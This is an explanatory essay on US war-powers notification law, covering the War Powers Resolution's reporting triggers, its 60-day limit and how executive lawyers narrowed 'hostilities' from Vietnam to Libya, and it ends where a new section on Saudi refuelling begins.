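# How governments read and avoid legal duties to notify the use of armed force and powerful technology

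## What is a notification trigger, and what does the War Powers Resolution require?

A notification duty legally requires a government to tell the legislature that it has taken, or is about to take, some action. Lawmakers mostly attach such duties to powers that a government can use quickly and partly out of sight, such as sending forces into combat, running covert operations and selling arms. More recently, they have written similar duties for companies that build frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The event or condition that starts the duty is called its trigger. The party that must report is usually also the first to judge whether the trigger has occurred. A duty is self-triggered if it has no effect until that party decides that the trigger has occurred.

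Every notification duty has the same few parts, and Section 8 of the US Special Foreign Assistance Act of January 1971 shows them all. The section, a copy of which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *War Powers Resolution Legislative History (2)*, dealt with extra aid to Cambodia. The party bound was the president, and the act covered was his use of certain special powers to send Cambodia more aid than Congress had voted. The threshold word was "exercise", which left little to argue about because a president who invokes a numbered section of an aid law knows that he has done so. The deadline was 30 days before he used the powers, or ten if he certified an emergency in writing. The notice went to the Speaker of the House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and it had to state the section he was using, the extent of the aid and the reasons for it. If he gave no notice,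 he could not lawfully use the powers.

Notification of this kind is the weakest of three things a legislature can demand, because the government only has to inform it. Consultation means the government asks for the legislature's view before acting but may ignore it. Authorisation means the government needs the legislature's legal consent. Politicians often blur the three. Kaine and Young (2021), two US senators from opposite parties, complain in *War, Diplomacy, and Congressional Involvement* that President Obama's June 2014 statements on possible strikes against the Islamic State mentioned consulting Congress but not seeking its authorisation. They value consultation because it can test a president's assumptions, but say it cannot replace a vote.

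The timing of notice matters as much, because legislators can object more easily before force is used than when troops are already under fire. A law can also combine consent with a duty to notify. The 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq gave the president Congress's consent but still required him to report before the first military action or within 48 hours of it.

### Vietnam, Cambodia and the drafting of the Resolution

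The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) of the U.S. Congress is the best-known notification duty and the one argued over the longest. Despite its misleading name, it is a binding law. The Congressional Research Service points out in *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) that Congress passed it as a joint resolution that met the constitutional requirements for lawmaking. It is commonly called the "War Powers Act", which was the title of the Senate's version.

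Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in response to two undeclared wars, in Korea and Vietnam. Truman sent forces to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress to declare war. In Vietnam, many members of Congress believed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution had given the president authority to fight, but the Nixon administration said it did not rely on that resolution. When the House debated the War Powers bill on 25 June 1973, American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia, in a campaign the administration had secretly begun in 1969. One supporter of the bill told the House that confusion over the president's authority had divided the country over Vietnam and was doing so again over Cambodia (Congressional Record, 1973). That summer, Congress also barred spending on combat in or over Indochina after 15 August.

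The House and Senate disagreed about whether the law should list the circumstances in which a president could send forces to fight without a declaration of war. The Senate bill included such a list, with examples such as repelling an attack or protecting Americans during an evacuation. Representative Bingham, a sponsor of the House bill, which had no list, argued that a broad one would give the president unlimited authority and a narrow one might restrict him too much in an unforeseen crisis. The conference committee that merged the bills put a short list into section 2(c): a declaration of war, specific statutory authorisation, or an attack on the United States or its forces. But *Deschler's Precedents*, the House's compilation of its own practice, observes that no later section refers back to it. Within weeks of enactment the State Department was calling section 2(c) a mere statement of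 policy, which leaves the Resolution's procedural requirements.

The other dispute was over what should happen if Congress did nothing. The House bill gave the president 120 days, after which the forces had to leave unless Congress had voted to let them stay. Representative Parris objected that Congress could barely "clear its throat" in 120 days, and he backed a rival bill that would count a failure to vote as approval. Representative Burke of Florida argued that if the law had existed at the time of the Gulf of Tonkin incident, Congress would have authorized President Johnson's war anyway. He was probably right, which is a reason to expect less from a procedure that forces a vote, but hardly a reason to do without one.

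The final text kept the House's default and halved the time, to 60 days. Nixon vetoed it on 24 October 1973. He objected that a statute could not take away powers the Constitution had given him, and that these powers would lapse if Congress did nothing. On 7 November the House overrode him by 284 votes to 135, four more than it needed, and the Senate by 75 to 18.

### What the president must do

Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing forces into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities. He must then keep consulting regularly until the forces are out. An earlier House bill had asked for consultation only "whenever feasible", according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *War Powers Resolution (1973)*. Somebody still has to judge what is possible under the later phrase,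 though it sounds stricter. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose Justice Department lawyers advise the executive branch, addressed the duty in its *Overview of the War Powers Resolution* (1984). The *Overview* concludes that since section 3 does not demand advance consultation in all cases, it cannot technically stop a deployment of any length. It contrasts section 3 with a bill of the early 1980s that would have made the president wait 30 days after giving notice before sending forces to joint exercises in Central America.

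Section 4(a) contains the reporting duty. In the absence of a declaration of war, the president has 48 hours to report in writing whenever he introduces forces:

1. into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in them;
2. into another country's territory, airspace or waters with equipment for combat, unless they go there only for supply, replacement, repair or training;
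3. in numbers that substantially enlarge the combat-equipped forces already in a foreign nation.

The report goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. It must describe the circumstances that made the deployment necessary, cite the constitutional and legislative authority for it, and estimate its scope and duration. Congress may request more information under section 4(b). Section 4(c) requires the president to send updates at least every six months for as long as the situation lasts.

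All three triggers require a report, but only the first starts a deadline for ending the use of force. This difference is easy to miss because it depends on a cross-reference. Section 5(b) gives the president 60 calendar days from the day he submits a report "pursuant to section 4(a)(1)" or the day such a report "is required to be submitted", whichever comes first. It does not mention the second and third triggers. A president who sends ten thousand combat-equipped soldiers to a peaceful allied country must therefore tell Congress within 48 hours, but section 5(b) does not limit how long they can stay.

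The words "or is required to be submitted" are meant to stop a president from avoiding the 60-day limit by not submitting a report. On paper, the 60 days start when the facts require a report, whether or not the president files one.

Congress can lift the limit by declaring war or specifically authorising the operation, or it can extend the period by law. The limit also does not apply if an armed attack on the United States leaves Congress physically unable to meet. The president can add up to 30 days, but only by certifying in writing that unavoidable military necessity concerning the forces' safety requires their continued use while he brings about their prompt removal. Section 5(c) provides for Congress to order forces out sooner by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature, but the executive has treated that power as void since the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision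 of 1983.

Section 8 also bars anyone from inferring authority to enter hostilities from an appropriations act or any other statute, unless the statute specifically authorises the action and states that it is meant as authorisation under the Resolution. A treaty counts only if a statute of that kind implements it. Before this rule, as the Office of Legal Counsel admits, the executive could have read many appropriations as implied consent to keep fighting. Section 8(c) widens the word "introduction" to include assigning American personnel to command, coordinate, accompany or help move foreign forces that are in hostilities or face an imminent threat of them. Section 8(d) disclaims any intention to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or the President, so both can cite it in their favour.

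### The word "hostilities"

So Congress could define a term when it wanted to. It did not define "hostilities", the one on which the 60 days depend.

According to the Office of Legal Counsel's summary of the House committee's report on the bill, the committee preferred "hostilities" to "armed combat" because it was the broader term, and took it to cover "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". The earlier House bill had used "armed conflict" as its threshold. The committee evidently wanted a word that could apply before fighting began.

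The reason it then left "hostilities" undefined is less clear. The closest explanation in the House debate concerns a different choice. The supporter who raised Cambodia praised the bill for avoiding "precise and inflexible definitions of the war powers" and for not describing the conditions in which a president may deploy troops, which he said would bring rigidity into national security. The same reasoning could also explain the lack of a definition for "hostilities", but he did not apply it to that word. Leaving a threshold word undefined gives discretion to whoever applies it, and executive lawyers later read "hostilities" far more narrowly than the committee had.

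### The clock in an invented case

Suppose American aircraft begin bombing missile sites in an imaginary country, Verdania, at noon on 1 March 2027. Congress has neither declared war nor authorised the operation, and everyone agrees the bombing counts as hostilities. A report under section 4(a)(1) is due by noon on 3 March.

| What the president does | The 60 days run from | Last day for the operation | Last day with the full extension |
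|---|---|---|---|
| Reports early, on 2 March | 2 March | 1 May | 31 May |
| Reports late, on 20 March | 3 March | 2 May | 1 June |
| Never reports | 3 March | 2 May | 1 June |

If the president reports a day before the deadline, his time limit starts a day sooner, but reporting late doesn't extend it. Even with the full extension, he has 92 days from the first bombing.

Section 6 sets a timetable for Congress within those dates. If the deadline is 2 May, an authorising bill gets priority if a member introduces it by 2 April. The first chamber's committee should report the bill by 8 April and the second chamber's by 18 April. If the chambers pass different versions, a conference committee should file its report by 28 April. The chambers can vote to depart from parts of this schedule.

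Suppose instead that the president's lawyers conclude that the bombing does not amount to actual or imminent hostilities. The aircraft still entered foreign airspace equipped for combat, so a report under section 4(a)(2) is due at the same hour on 3 March, with the same contents. Congress will receive updates every six months, but there is no deadline for ending the operation. Members who disagree can argue that a section 4(a)(1) report was "required" all along and that the operation becomes unlawful after 2 May. The text supports them if they are right about the facts, but the Resolution does not specify who decides whether they are.

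### Whose reading prevails

Within the executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the attorney general, the White House and the departments, settles how the War Powers Resolution is read. The International Crisis Group notes in *Bending the Guardrails* (2024) that the executive treats OLC's guidance as binding and that the office releases only some of its opinions to the public. A general or State Department lawyer who reads "hostilities" more broadly than OLC does therefore cannot act on that reading. Outsiders can disagree, but the president submits the report and needs no one else's ruling before filing it or deciding not to. OLC wrote in its 1984 memorandum that the administration would generally have to resist attempts by members of Congress to bring such questions before the federal courts.

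OLC has not claimed that presidents may ignore the reporting rules. In a 1980 opinion on possible military action in Iran, the Justice Department concluded that the Resolution leaves the president's constitutional power unchanged but imposes duties to consult and report. The 1984 memorandum states that the executive has never seen a constitutional problem in the reporting provisions, so it has no constitutional reason to read them narrowly.

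It even records a case in which OLC took the broader view. Early in the Reagan administration, the State Department's legal adviser argued that the six-monthly updates applied only to deployments under section 4(a)(1). OLC disagreed, because Congress could have written that limit into section 4(c) and had not. Its other reason was that the legal adviser's reading would force the government to reveal, after six months, whether it thought a deployment fell under section 4(a)(1) or section 4(a)(2). The administration, "like its predecessors", considered it important never to have to say.

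## How have presidents worded, timed and withheld their reports since 1973?

Presidents since Ford have told Congress about most of their military operations, usually on time, but they have hardly ever told it which of the three triggers they were reporting under. The Congressional Research Service, which works for members of Congress, lists the reports in its history of the War Powers Resolution. The March 2019 edition lists 168 between 1975 and March 2017, only one of which cited section 4(a)(1). *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), a newer but shorter overview from the same service, refers readers to that history for past cases.

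The other collection comes from the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University's law school. Its lead researcher, Tess Bridgeman, had been a legal adviser to President Obama's National Security Council. Bridgeman's *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020) analyses all the unclassified reports that presidents had filed under the 48-hour rule by the end of 2019. The center has kept adding to the database, and its *Methodology* gives later totals.

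| Who counted | What they counted | Total | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | All reports under the Resolution | 168 | March 2017 |
| Bridgeman | Unclassified 48-hour reports | 105 | December 2019 |
| Reiss Center on Law and Security | Unclassified 48-hour reports | More than 120 | July 2025 |
| Reiss Center on Law and Security | Six-monthly updates | More than 80 | March 2025 |

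The first total is probably larger than the second because it includes the six-monthly updates, which the Reiss researchers count separately. They started from the Congressional Research Service's list, added letters they found in White House and congressional records, and then read every letter for its purpose, legal basis, expected duration and likely trigger. Presidents seldom name the trigger, so the researchers inferred it, using the executive's interpretation of disputed terms. On that basis, 38 of the 105 letters reported actual or imminent hostilities, 56 a combat-equipped deployment and 21 a substantial enlargement, with some letters fitting more than one category. The figure of 38 is best read as a minimum, because the House committee's broader idea of hostilities would probably cover more letters.

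The number of reports each president filed is easy to misread. Nixon filed none, and Carter reported only the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Obama filed 22 reports in his second term and Reagan filed eight in his, but all eight of Reagan's concerned force against other states, whereas many reports by other presidents dealt with evacuations or embassy guards. Bridgeman adds that a president who reports borderline cases may simply be more open.

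Neither collection can reveal an operation that a president kept secret. The Reiss database leaves out wholly classified reports, such as the one Trump sent in January 2020 on the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. It also omits covert operations, because the executive holds that the Resolution applies only to the armed forces. To look for gaps, the researchers compared the reports with two Congressional Research Service lists of American military activity abroad. *Instances of Use of United States Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2023* (Torreon and Plagakis, 2023) is a later edition of one of them. That list cannot fill every gap because it omits covert action, disaster relief and training, as Aftergood (2019) noted in *Use of US Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2019*.

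### The *Mayaguez* letter

Ford sent the first reports in the spring of 1975, as South Vietnam collapsed. A message to him about the first one (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) explains that lawyers at the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department had jointly decided that the law applied and drafted the letter. It also warned him that a *New York Times* reporter already had the story. On 30 April Ford reported the evacuation of Saigon to Congress. He wrote that American ground forces had at times returned fire and that aircraft had suppressed anti-aircraft guns, but he cited section 4 without specifying a subsection.

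Two weeks later he was more specific. On 12 May Cambodian patrol boats had seized the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, with its crew. The next day American aircraft fired warning shots across its bow, and American forces later sank or destroyed three patrol boats. Marines then retook the ship and assaulted a nearby island, while carrier aircraft struck targets on the mainland. The whole crew was safe aboard an American warship by about 11:30 p.m. on 14 May, Washington time.

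Ford's report is dated 15 May. In the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker and the President Pro Tem* (1975), he told the two leaders that he was "taking note of Section 4(a)(1)", but claimed to have acted under his constitutional powers alone. According to the letter, American forces had begun to withdraw; the Congressional Research Service describes them as already clear of the area when he reported. On either account, naming the section placed almost no constraint on him, because the 60 days would have run until mid-July and the operation had taken about two days. No other president had named section 4(a)(1) by the end of 2019.

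### Wording that leaves the 60 days in doubt

Later presidents settled on reporting "consistent with" the Resolution and avoid "pursuant to", the wording section 5(b) uses for a report that starts the clock. Trump used "consistent with" in his letter of 2 March 2026 on the bombing of Iran, quoted by ABC News (2026). The phrase lets a president inform Congress without conceding that the law obliges him to. The Reiss Center on Law and Security suggests that presidents may be trying to preserve the argument that it does not, but considers the distinction unimportant in practice because they have not contested the reporting rules.

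Leaving the trigger out of a report does more harm. The 60-day period can run without it, but Congress loses the president's admission of what American forces are doing abroad. Members who think a deadline is approaching must first prove it themselves, using information held mostly by the executive.

Section 4 also requires an estimate of duration, which could have helped them. In September 1982 Reagan wrote of the American force in Lebanon that it was "not possible at this time to predict the precise duration". He and his successors sent dozens of similar letters. By Bridgeman's count, 68 of the 105 reports said the operation would end when its mission was complete and gave no date. Only 29 gave a specific duration, and in 24 of those cases the operation had lasted less than 48 hours. She accepts that duration can be hard to estimate so early, but notes that the Defense Department generally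 makes such calculations and should know more than it passes on. The next mandatory update can come six months after the first report, four months after the 60-day limit.

Presidents have also reported a long confrontation as separate incidents. During the Iran–Iraq war, Reagan sent the navy to protect shipping in the Persian Gulf and filed six reports on clashes with Iran between September 1987 and July 1988. In each of the last three, he told Congress, in these or similar words, that he regarded the incident as closed. His administration could then treat the next clash as the start of a new 60-day period.

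### One letter for many operations

The Reiss researchers found no six-monthly updates before the Clinton administration, even though OLC had advised under Reagan that they were due on every type of reported deployment. In March 1982, for instance, Reagan reported sending troops to a peacekeeping force in the Sinai, and that mission was still running when Bridgeman wrote in 2020.

Since 2004 presidents have reported all continuing operations in a single letter, sent twice a year. The White House gave the letters of June 2014 and December 2018 titles about the global deployment of "combat-equipped" forces. This wording follows section 4(a)(2), and reports under that section start no deadline, but the combined letters also cover wars such as the one in Afghanistan.

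Presidents put some of the detail in classified annexes. Members of Congress can read and discuss these only in secure facilities, with few or no aides, and voters cannot read them. The Reiss Center on Law and Security still hesitates to condemn the practice, because a president who had to publish everything might tell Congress less.

The combined letters matter more because the executive holds that forces deployed with Congress's authorisation need no new 48-hour report. Successive administrations have applied the 2001 authorisation, passed after the September 11 attacks, to armed groups that did not exist at the time. This broad reading reduces what the president must report separately, so new theatres of war can first appear as entries in a routine update.

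### Consultation in practice

The House committee that drafted the duty to consult rejected the idea that consulting was the same as informing, in a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In the committee's view, the decision had to be still pending, the president had to take part himself, and members had to have all the relevant information.

In the *Mayaguez* crisis the White House claimed credit for much less. A draft answer for the press, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, described the consultations as talks the previous night between the president's staff and congressional leaders, and added that they would have happened without the law. In August 1976 Ford's counsel, Philip Buchen, wrote that the practice had developed for the president to give notice of troop movements and consult the leadership on the problem and "his intended solution". If the president already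 has a solution in mind, the leaders are mostly hearing about a decision. The file that holds Buchen's papers on the subject also contains contact sheets listing 22 of the 535 members of the U.S. Congress, with blank columns for time and place.

Consulting only a few members of Congress is a lesser fault than consulting them late. The House bill itself called for consulting the leadership and the relevant committees, and the conference committee removed even that to give the president more flexibility. But leaders who hear of an operation when the orders are ready can do little to change it. The executive's best argument for consulting so late, or not at all, is secrecy. That argument applies most clearly to a hostage rescue like Carter's, which depends on surprise, and is much weaker for a deployment that takes weeks to prepare. Bridgeman, writing in Just Security, concludes that the consultation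 rules have not helped Congress play its constitutional part in decisions on war.

### Operations that presidents did not report

Military advisers were among the deployments the drafters most wanted reported. The House committee observed that its bill would have required Kennedy to report in 1962, when he raised the number of American advisers in Vietnam from 700 to 16,000. The Senate committee wanted to prevent a repeat of the secret advisory work in Laos. Yet in the 1980s the executive filed no 48-hour reports on its advisers in El Salvador or on similar missions elsewhere in Central America. According to Bridgeman, these missions arguably met none of the reporting triggers because the Americans kept away from areas where fighting was likely and were not "combat-equipped".

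That argument is hard to reconcile with events in Honduras on 25 March 1986, when unarmed American military helicopters carried Honduran troops to the border to repel Nicaraguan forces. Under section 8(c), helping to move foreign troops into imminent fighting counts as introducing American forces, with no exception for unarmed crews.

Presidents have sometimes reported one incident but not a similar one. The Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but not the shooting down of Libyan jets in 1981, and no report followed a similar incident in 1989. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told a House committee in 1986 that an isolated act of self-defence during a peaceful operation should not normally count as an introduction into hostilities. An unreported case can become a precedent. In June 1984 American surveillance aircraft helped Saudi Arabia shoot down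 Iranian planes, and Bridgeman suggests that the lack of a report made it easier not to report later support when partners did the firing. The Obama and Trump administrations did not treat the refuelling of Saudi aircraft over Yemen as reportable. No one has found a 48-hour report on a cyber operation.

### What presidents accept and what they resist

OLC has accepted the Resolution's reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service therefore goes too far, at least on reporting, when it writes that every president since 1973 has considered the Resolution an unconstitutional infringement of his authority. In 1976, Buchen saw no point in challenging the notice and consultation that the U.S. Congress had required. His "more serious objection" was to the clause that ends an operation after a fixed time. Later officials added that a deadline encourages an enemy to hold out. The Congressional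 Research Service believes the time limit has been a major reason presidents avoid section 4(a)(1) and Congress has seldom insisted on it. Executive lawyers also have a motive to limit the detail in reports, since a fuller letter could become the standard for the next one.

Apart from the time limit, presidents' record of compliance is fairly good. Bridgeman finds that presidents after Nixon have largely met the duty to report. Only two of the 105 letters failed to cite a legal authority, and the Reiss researchers noticed only a few that seemed late. Defense One (2026) also reports that presidents usually filed within 48 hours, even while calling the law unconstitutional. Most of the unreported activity in the Reiss sample had not triggered the duty to report, at least in the executive's view, but the executive is judging its own compliance by its own definitions. What remains is an improvement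 on the secrecy over Cambodia, though Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, calls it "a minimal reporting framework".

Presidents have been much less willing to cite section 4(a)(1), the provision that starts the time limit on their operations. Of the 38 reports that described hostilities even by the executive's narrow definition, 17 concerned operations that lasted only a day or two, so the limit made no difference. It could have mattered in the other 21, but the president did not cite section 4(a)(1) in any of them. At the 60-day mark in 2026, Trump acknowledged that hostilities with Iran had begun on 28 February, which Bridgeman singled out as unusual at a session summarised in Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*.

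## How did executive lawyers narrow "hostilities" before 2025?

The 60-day limit applies whether or not a president cites section 4(a)(1), so if he wants to keep fighting past it without a vote, his lawyers have to argue that no report was required under that section. Since 1975 they have usually argued this by reading "hostilities" narrowly, and each administration has been able to cite its predecessors.

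### The definitions of 1975 and 1980

Secretary of State Kissinger (1974) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Letter of October 7, 1974, to Hon. Thomas E. Morgan* that the legal counsels of the State and Defense Departments would share responsibility under the reporting rule. So when Congress asked the two counsels in 1975 what "hostilities" meant, Monroe Leigh of the State Department and Martin Hoffmann of the Defense Department replied together. They wrote that hostilities required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They considered hostilities imminent when hostile fire posed a serious risk to the safety of American forces.

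In 1973, the House committee had read "hostilities" to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", so the 60 days could begin while two forces were still facing each other. The executive lawyers' 1975 definition required someone to be shooting at American units or about to. The International Crisis Group observes that the 1975 definition has generally prevailed.

The best defence of the lawyers comes from Senator Jacob Javits, one of the Resolution's principal sponsors. *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011), by a later State Department legal adviser, quotes him telling a 1971 hearing that the bill relied on existing "experience and precedent" and did not try to define "hostilities". At a House hearing in 1973, Javits admitted that the word was open to different interpretations and said the decision "would be for the President to make". His statements explain the missing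 definition better than anything in the House debate, and they help the executive. But deciding whether the facts meet a standard does not entitle a president to choose the standard, and the House committee had described one.

In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes, the United States reinforced its troops in South Korea. The acting legal adviser explained in the State Department's *War Powers and Korean Deployments* (1976) why he did not recommend reporting the deployment to Congress. Yet the standoff was arguably the kind of confrontation without gunfire that the House committee had meant "hostilities" to cover.

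The Justice Department's OLC went further in February 1980, while Iran was holding American hostages. The attorney general had asked about keeping the fleet in the Persian Gulf despite some risk of combat, rescuing the hostages or retaliating for harm to them, and repelling an assault on the region. OLC concluded in *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* that the president could order all of these on his own authority. It endorsed the 1975 definition and added that the Resolution mainly concerned "full military engagements" rather than sporadic attacks on forces stationed abroad.

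OLC also narrowed the word "introduction". It doubted that the consultation and reporting rules covered troops who were lawfully stationed abroad and returned fire when attacked, because introducing forces seemed to require "an active decision" to place them in a hostile situation. This reading might let a president avoid those rules by stationing troops where an attack was likely and waiting for it. OLC could have replied that sending them there would itself be the active decision, but later lawyers did not always read the opinion that way.

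The opinion also argued that the limits on the president's power were "a function of historical practice" and of his political relationship with Congress. *The Unhappy Legal History of the War Powers Resolution* counts this method as part of OLC's "surgery" on the law. If practice helps to make the law, every operation that Congress tolerates strengthens the president's case for the next one. OLC also accepted that Congress could constitutionally impose the 60-day limit, and Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, confirmed that this was still the executive's view. An administration that accepts the limit as valid but wants to keep fighting after 60 days has to argue about what the resolution's words mean.

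### Lebanon, the Persian Gulf and Somalia

In 1983 about 1,600 American marines were serving in Lebanon as part of a multinational force, with some 2,000 more on ships and bases nearby. Repeated attacks on their positions killed four and wounded several dozen, but the Reagan administration argued that they were not in hostilities. Congress disagreed and passed the Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution, a statute declaring that section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution had applied since 29 August and authorising the force for 18 months. Reagan signed it on 12 October but stated that isolated attacks did not necessarily amount to hostilities, even if they killed Americans. Both sides could therefore keep their own reading of the word. Eleven days after the signing, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members at their barracks in Beirut.

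Koh later listed Lebanon among the conflicts in which earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule. He described the Reagan administration's position correctly, but he also claimed that Congress and the executive branch had worked out the meaning of "hostilities" together. Lebanon is poor evidence for that claim because Congress had passed a law rejecting the president's reading. His other example from 1983 was Grenada, where the administration did not acknowledge hostilities even though 1,900 American troops landed and nearly twenty died in combat.

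In the Persian Gulf, the Reagan administration's lawyers looked for breaks between clashes. Reagan reported each fight with Iran separately and called the later ones closed, which assumed that hostilities end when the shooting stops. In March 1988 the State Department told the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that whether hostilities existed depended on all the circumstances relating to "the threat to U.S. forces at the time". If lawyers assess that threat one day at a time, it falls after every clash.

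The objection is that the navy kept escorting tankers through the same waters between clashes. Section 4(a)(1) also covers imminent involvement in hostilities, and the danger of another attack remained. The administration could reply that an order to withdraw from a fight makes little sense once the fight is over, and that Congress had not specified how long a pause must last. This reply is less convincing because, according to the International Crisis Group, the government treated the clashes as parts of a single war in a case before the International Court of Justice.

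The State Department made a related argument about Somalia. In May 1993, several thousand American troops were still in the country or on ships offshore, including a quick-reaction force of about 1,300, and the fighting continued through the summer. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record on 28 September, the department's Wendy Sherman told Representative Benjamin Gilman that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal under the 60-day rule. Five days later, a battle began in Mogadishu in which 18 American soldiers died.

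Guerrilla wars consist largely of intermittent engagements, as Vietnam did for long periods, so this reading could exclude much of what worried Congress. Koh's version of the executive's reply is that a mechanical reading would automatically cut off missions when presidents needed more flexibility. That concern is fair for a single ambush of peacekeepers, but much weaker after a summer of ground combat.

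### Kosovo and the appropriations argument

The air war over Kosovo was clearly sustained rather than intermittent. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 and flew more than 14,000 strike sorties. The United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft and dropped or fired over 23,000 weapons. President Clinton had reported on 26 March, so the 60 days ended on 25 May, but the bombing continued until 10 June.

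OLC defended the extra days in a December 2000 opinion. It argued that Congress had authorised the hostilities in May 1999 by passing an emergency appropriations act that paid for the campaign. It did not deny that there had been hostilities.

Section 8 bars inferring consent from appropriations, which seems to rule out this argument. The House had also split 213 to 213 in April on a measure supporting the air war. OLC replied that the Congress of 1973 could not bind the Congress of 1999, so section 8 could only guide how later laws are read. It added that the legislators who funded this campaign knew what they were paying for.

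OLC was right that a later statute can override an earlier one, but legislators can vote money for forces already in combat without approving of the war. OLC also issued its opinion eighteen months after the bombing ended, too late for Congress to correct the inference during the campaign.

### Libya in 2011

American and allied forces began attacking Libyan government forces on 19 March 2011, under a UN Security Council resolution to protect civilians. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March. In an opinion dated 1 April, OLC concluded that he had not needed congressional approval to begin, because the operation served important national interests and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fell short of war in the constitutional sense. American forces moved to a supporting role under NATO on 4 April. The operation continued past the 60th day, 20 May, without authorisation from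 Congress. On 15 June the administration explained to Congress why it thought the 60-day limit did not apply, and on 28 June Koh defended that position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Koh argued that four limits, taken together, kept the operation outside the 60-day rule:

1. The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO-led operation to protect civilians. They mainly provided intelligence and refuelling, while allies flew most of the sorties.
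2. The exposure of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties and were not in active exchanges of fire.
3. The risk of escalation was limited, since there were no American ground troops and little chance of a wider war.
4. The military means were limited. American strikes were confined to suppressing air defences and to attacks by Predator drones on particular targets, and the munitions dropped since the handover were a tiny fraction of those used in Kosovo.

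Koh presented this as a narrow claim and urged Congress to authorise the operation anyway. He said the conclusion might have changed if any of the four factors had been absent or different in degree, but he did not say how much bombing or how many casualties would have changed it. When Senator Richard Lugar asked in writing for the specific limits on the operation's duration, Koh repeated the four factors and gave no end date.

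The executive's own lawyers reportedly disagreed. emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, a blog post, relays a report by the journalist Charlie Savage that Obama had overruled lawyers at OLC, the Justice Department and the Defense Department. They included Caroline Krass, then acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the committee had invited the overruled lawyers but they declined to attend. If Savage was right, OLC's reading binds the executive branch only until the president chooses another. OLC's published opinion dealt with Obama's authority to begin the Libya operation, so it did not settle the matter.

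Lugar also pressed Koh on the fact that the House committee had chosen "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". Koh conceded that American forces were in an armed conflict under international law but denied that they were in hostilities, replying that these were separate legal tests. They may be, as the committee may not have been using "armed conflict" in its technical sense. Even so, it is hard to see how the broader word could exclude months of air strikes that the narrower one covered. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, also thought that Koh struggled with this argument.

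Chesney found Koh stronger on section 8(c), the clause on Americans who assist foreign forces. Koh argued that the section creates only a duty to notify, because otherwise assigning a single American to help a foreign army could start the 60-day limit. That result does sound absurd, but section 4(a) uses "introduced" for all three of its triggers, including the one that starts the limit, so Koh's distinction is weaker than Chesney suggests.

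### The four factors against the 1973 law

Koh repeatedly referred to the kind of hostilities "envisioned by" the 60-day rule, as if Congress had set a higher threshold for withdrawal than for reporting. Section 5(b) sets no higher threshold, because any hostilities that require a report under section 4(a)(1) also start the 60-day period.

The Resolution's requirements also do not depend on who leads an operation or whether the United Nations approves it. Koh cited section 8(b), which mentions joint military commands, as a sign that Congress was less worried about NATO operations. But that section only allows Americans to serve, without fresh authorisation, in the headquarters of joint commands that already existed in 1973. It does not exempt wars fought by NATO, although it was the natural place for Congress to do so.

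The wording better supports considering how exposed American forces are. Koh pointed out that the 60-day rule concerns the "introduction" of those forces "into hostilities", which suggests concern about the dangers they would face. He also argued that the Congress of 1973 cared mainly about their safety.

The law's stated purpose is wider. Under section 2(a), as quoted by the Justice Department, the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president should apply both to entering hostilities and to continuing in them. In the U.S. Senate's *War Powers*, the Senate committee had given the same purpose for its own bill. The committee traced the law's origins to fighting without valid authorisation in Laos and Cambodia as well as Vietnam, as the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993) notes. A Congress with the bombing of Cambodia in mind probably did not want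 to exempt air wars from the limit just because few Americans were dying in them.

Presidents have also reported operations that put Americans at little risk. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites the strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. It treats the reports as admissions that such strikes are hostilities. The reports are weaker evidence than an admission because presidents rarely name the trigger for reporting. Still, the triggers for deploying troops in a foreign country fit the 1998 strikes poorly, since those were cruise missile attacks launched from ships.

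Koh's third factor, the risk of escalation, is relevant to the law's purpose. He quoted a 1982 court decision that described the Resolution as a response to presidents who build up a war gradually until Congress is powerless to stop it. But a gradual build-up starts small, so if lawyers exempt an operation because it is still small, the limit may not apply until the war has grown and withdrawal has become harder. The administration that wants to continue the operation is also the one forecasting whether it will escalate.

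Considering the military means makes some sense, because nobody wants one exchange of shots to end a deployment. But the 60-day limit already prevents that in most cases, since an isolated clash ends long before the limit expires. Libya was a continuing campaign, and comparing it with Kosovo set a very high threshold for hostilities.

Koh's argument was stronger when he said that Libya was far from the Vietnam-style war that most members of Congress had in mind in 1973. He could also quote leaders of both parties who had said that Obama was within the law. Those remarks helped the president politically, but they did not count as authorisation under section 5(b). The four factors were good reasons for Congress to approve the operation, but they did little to show that its approval was optional.

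### Refuelling for Saudi Arabia and fighting the Houthis

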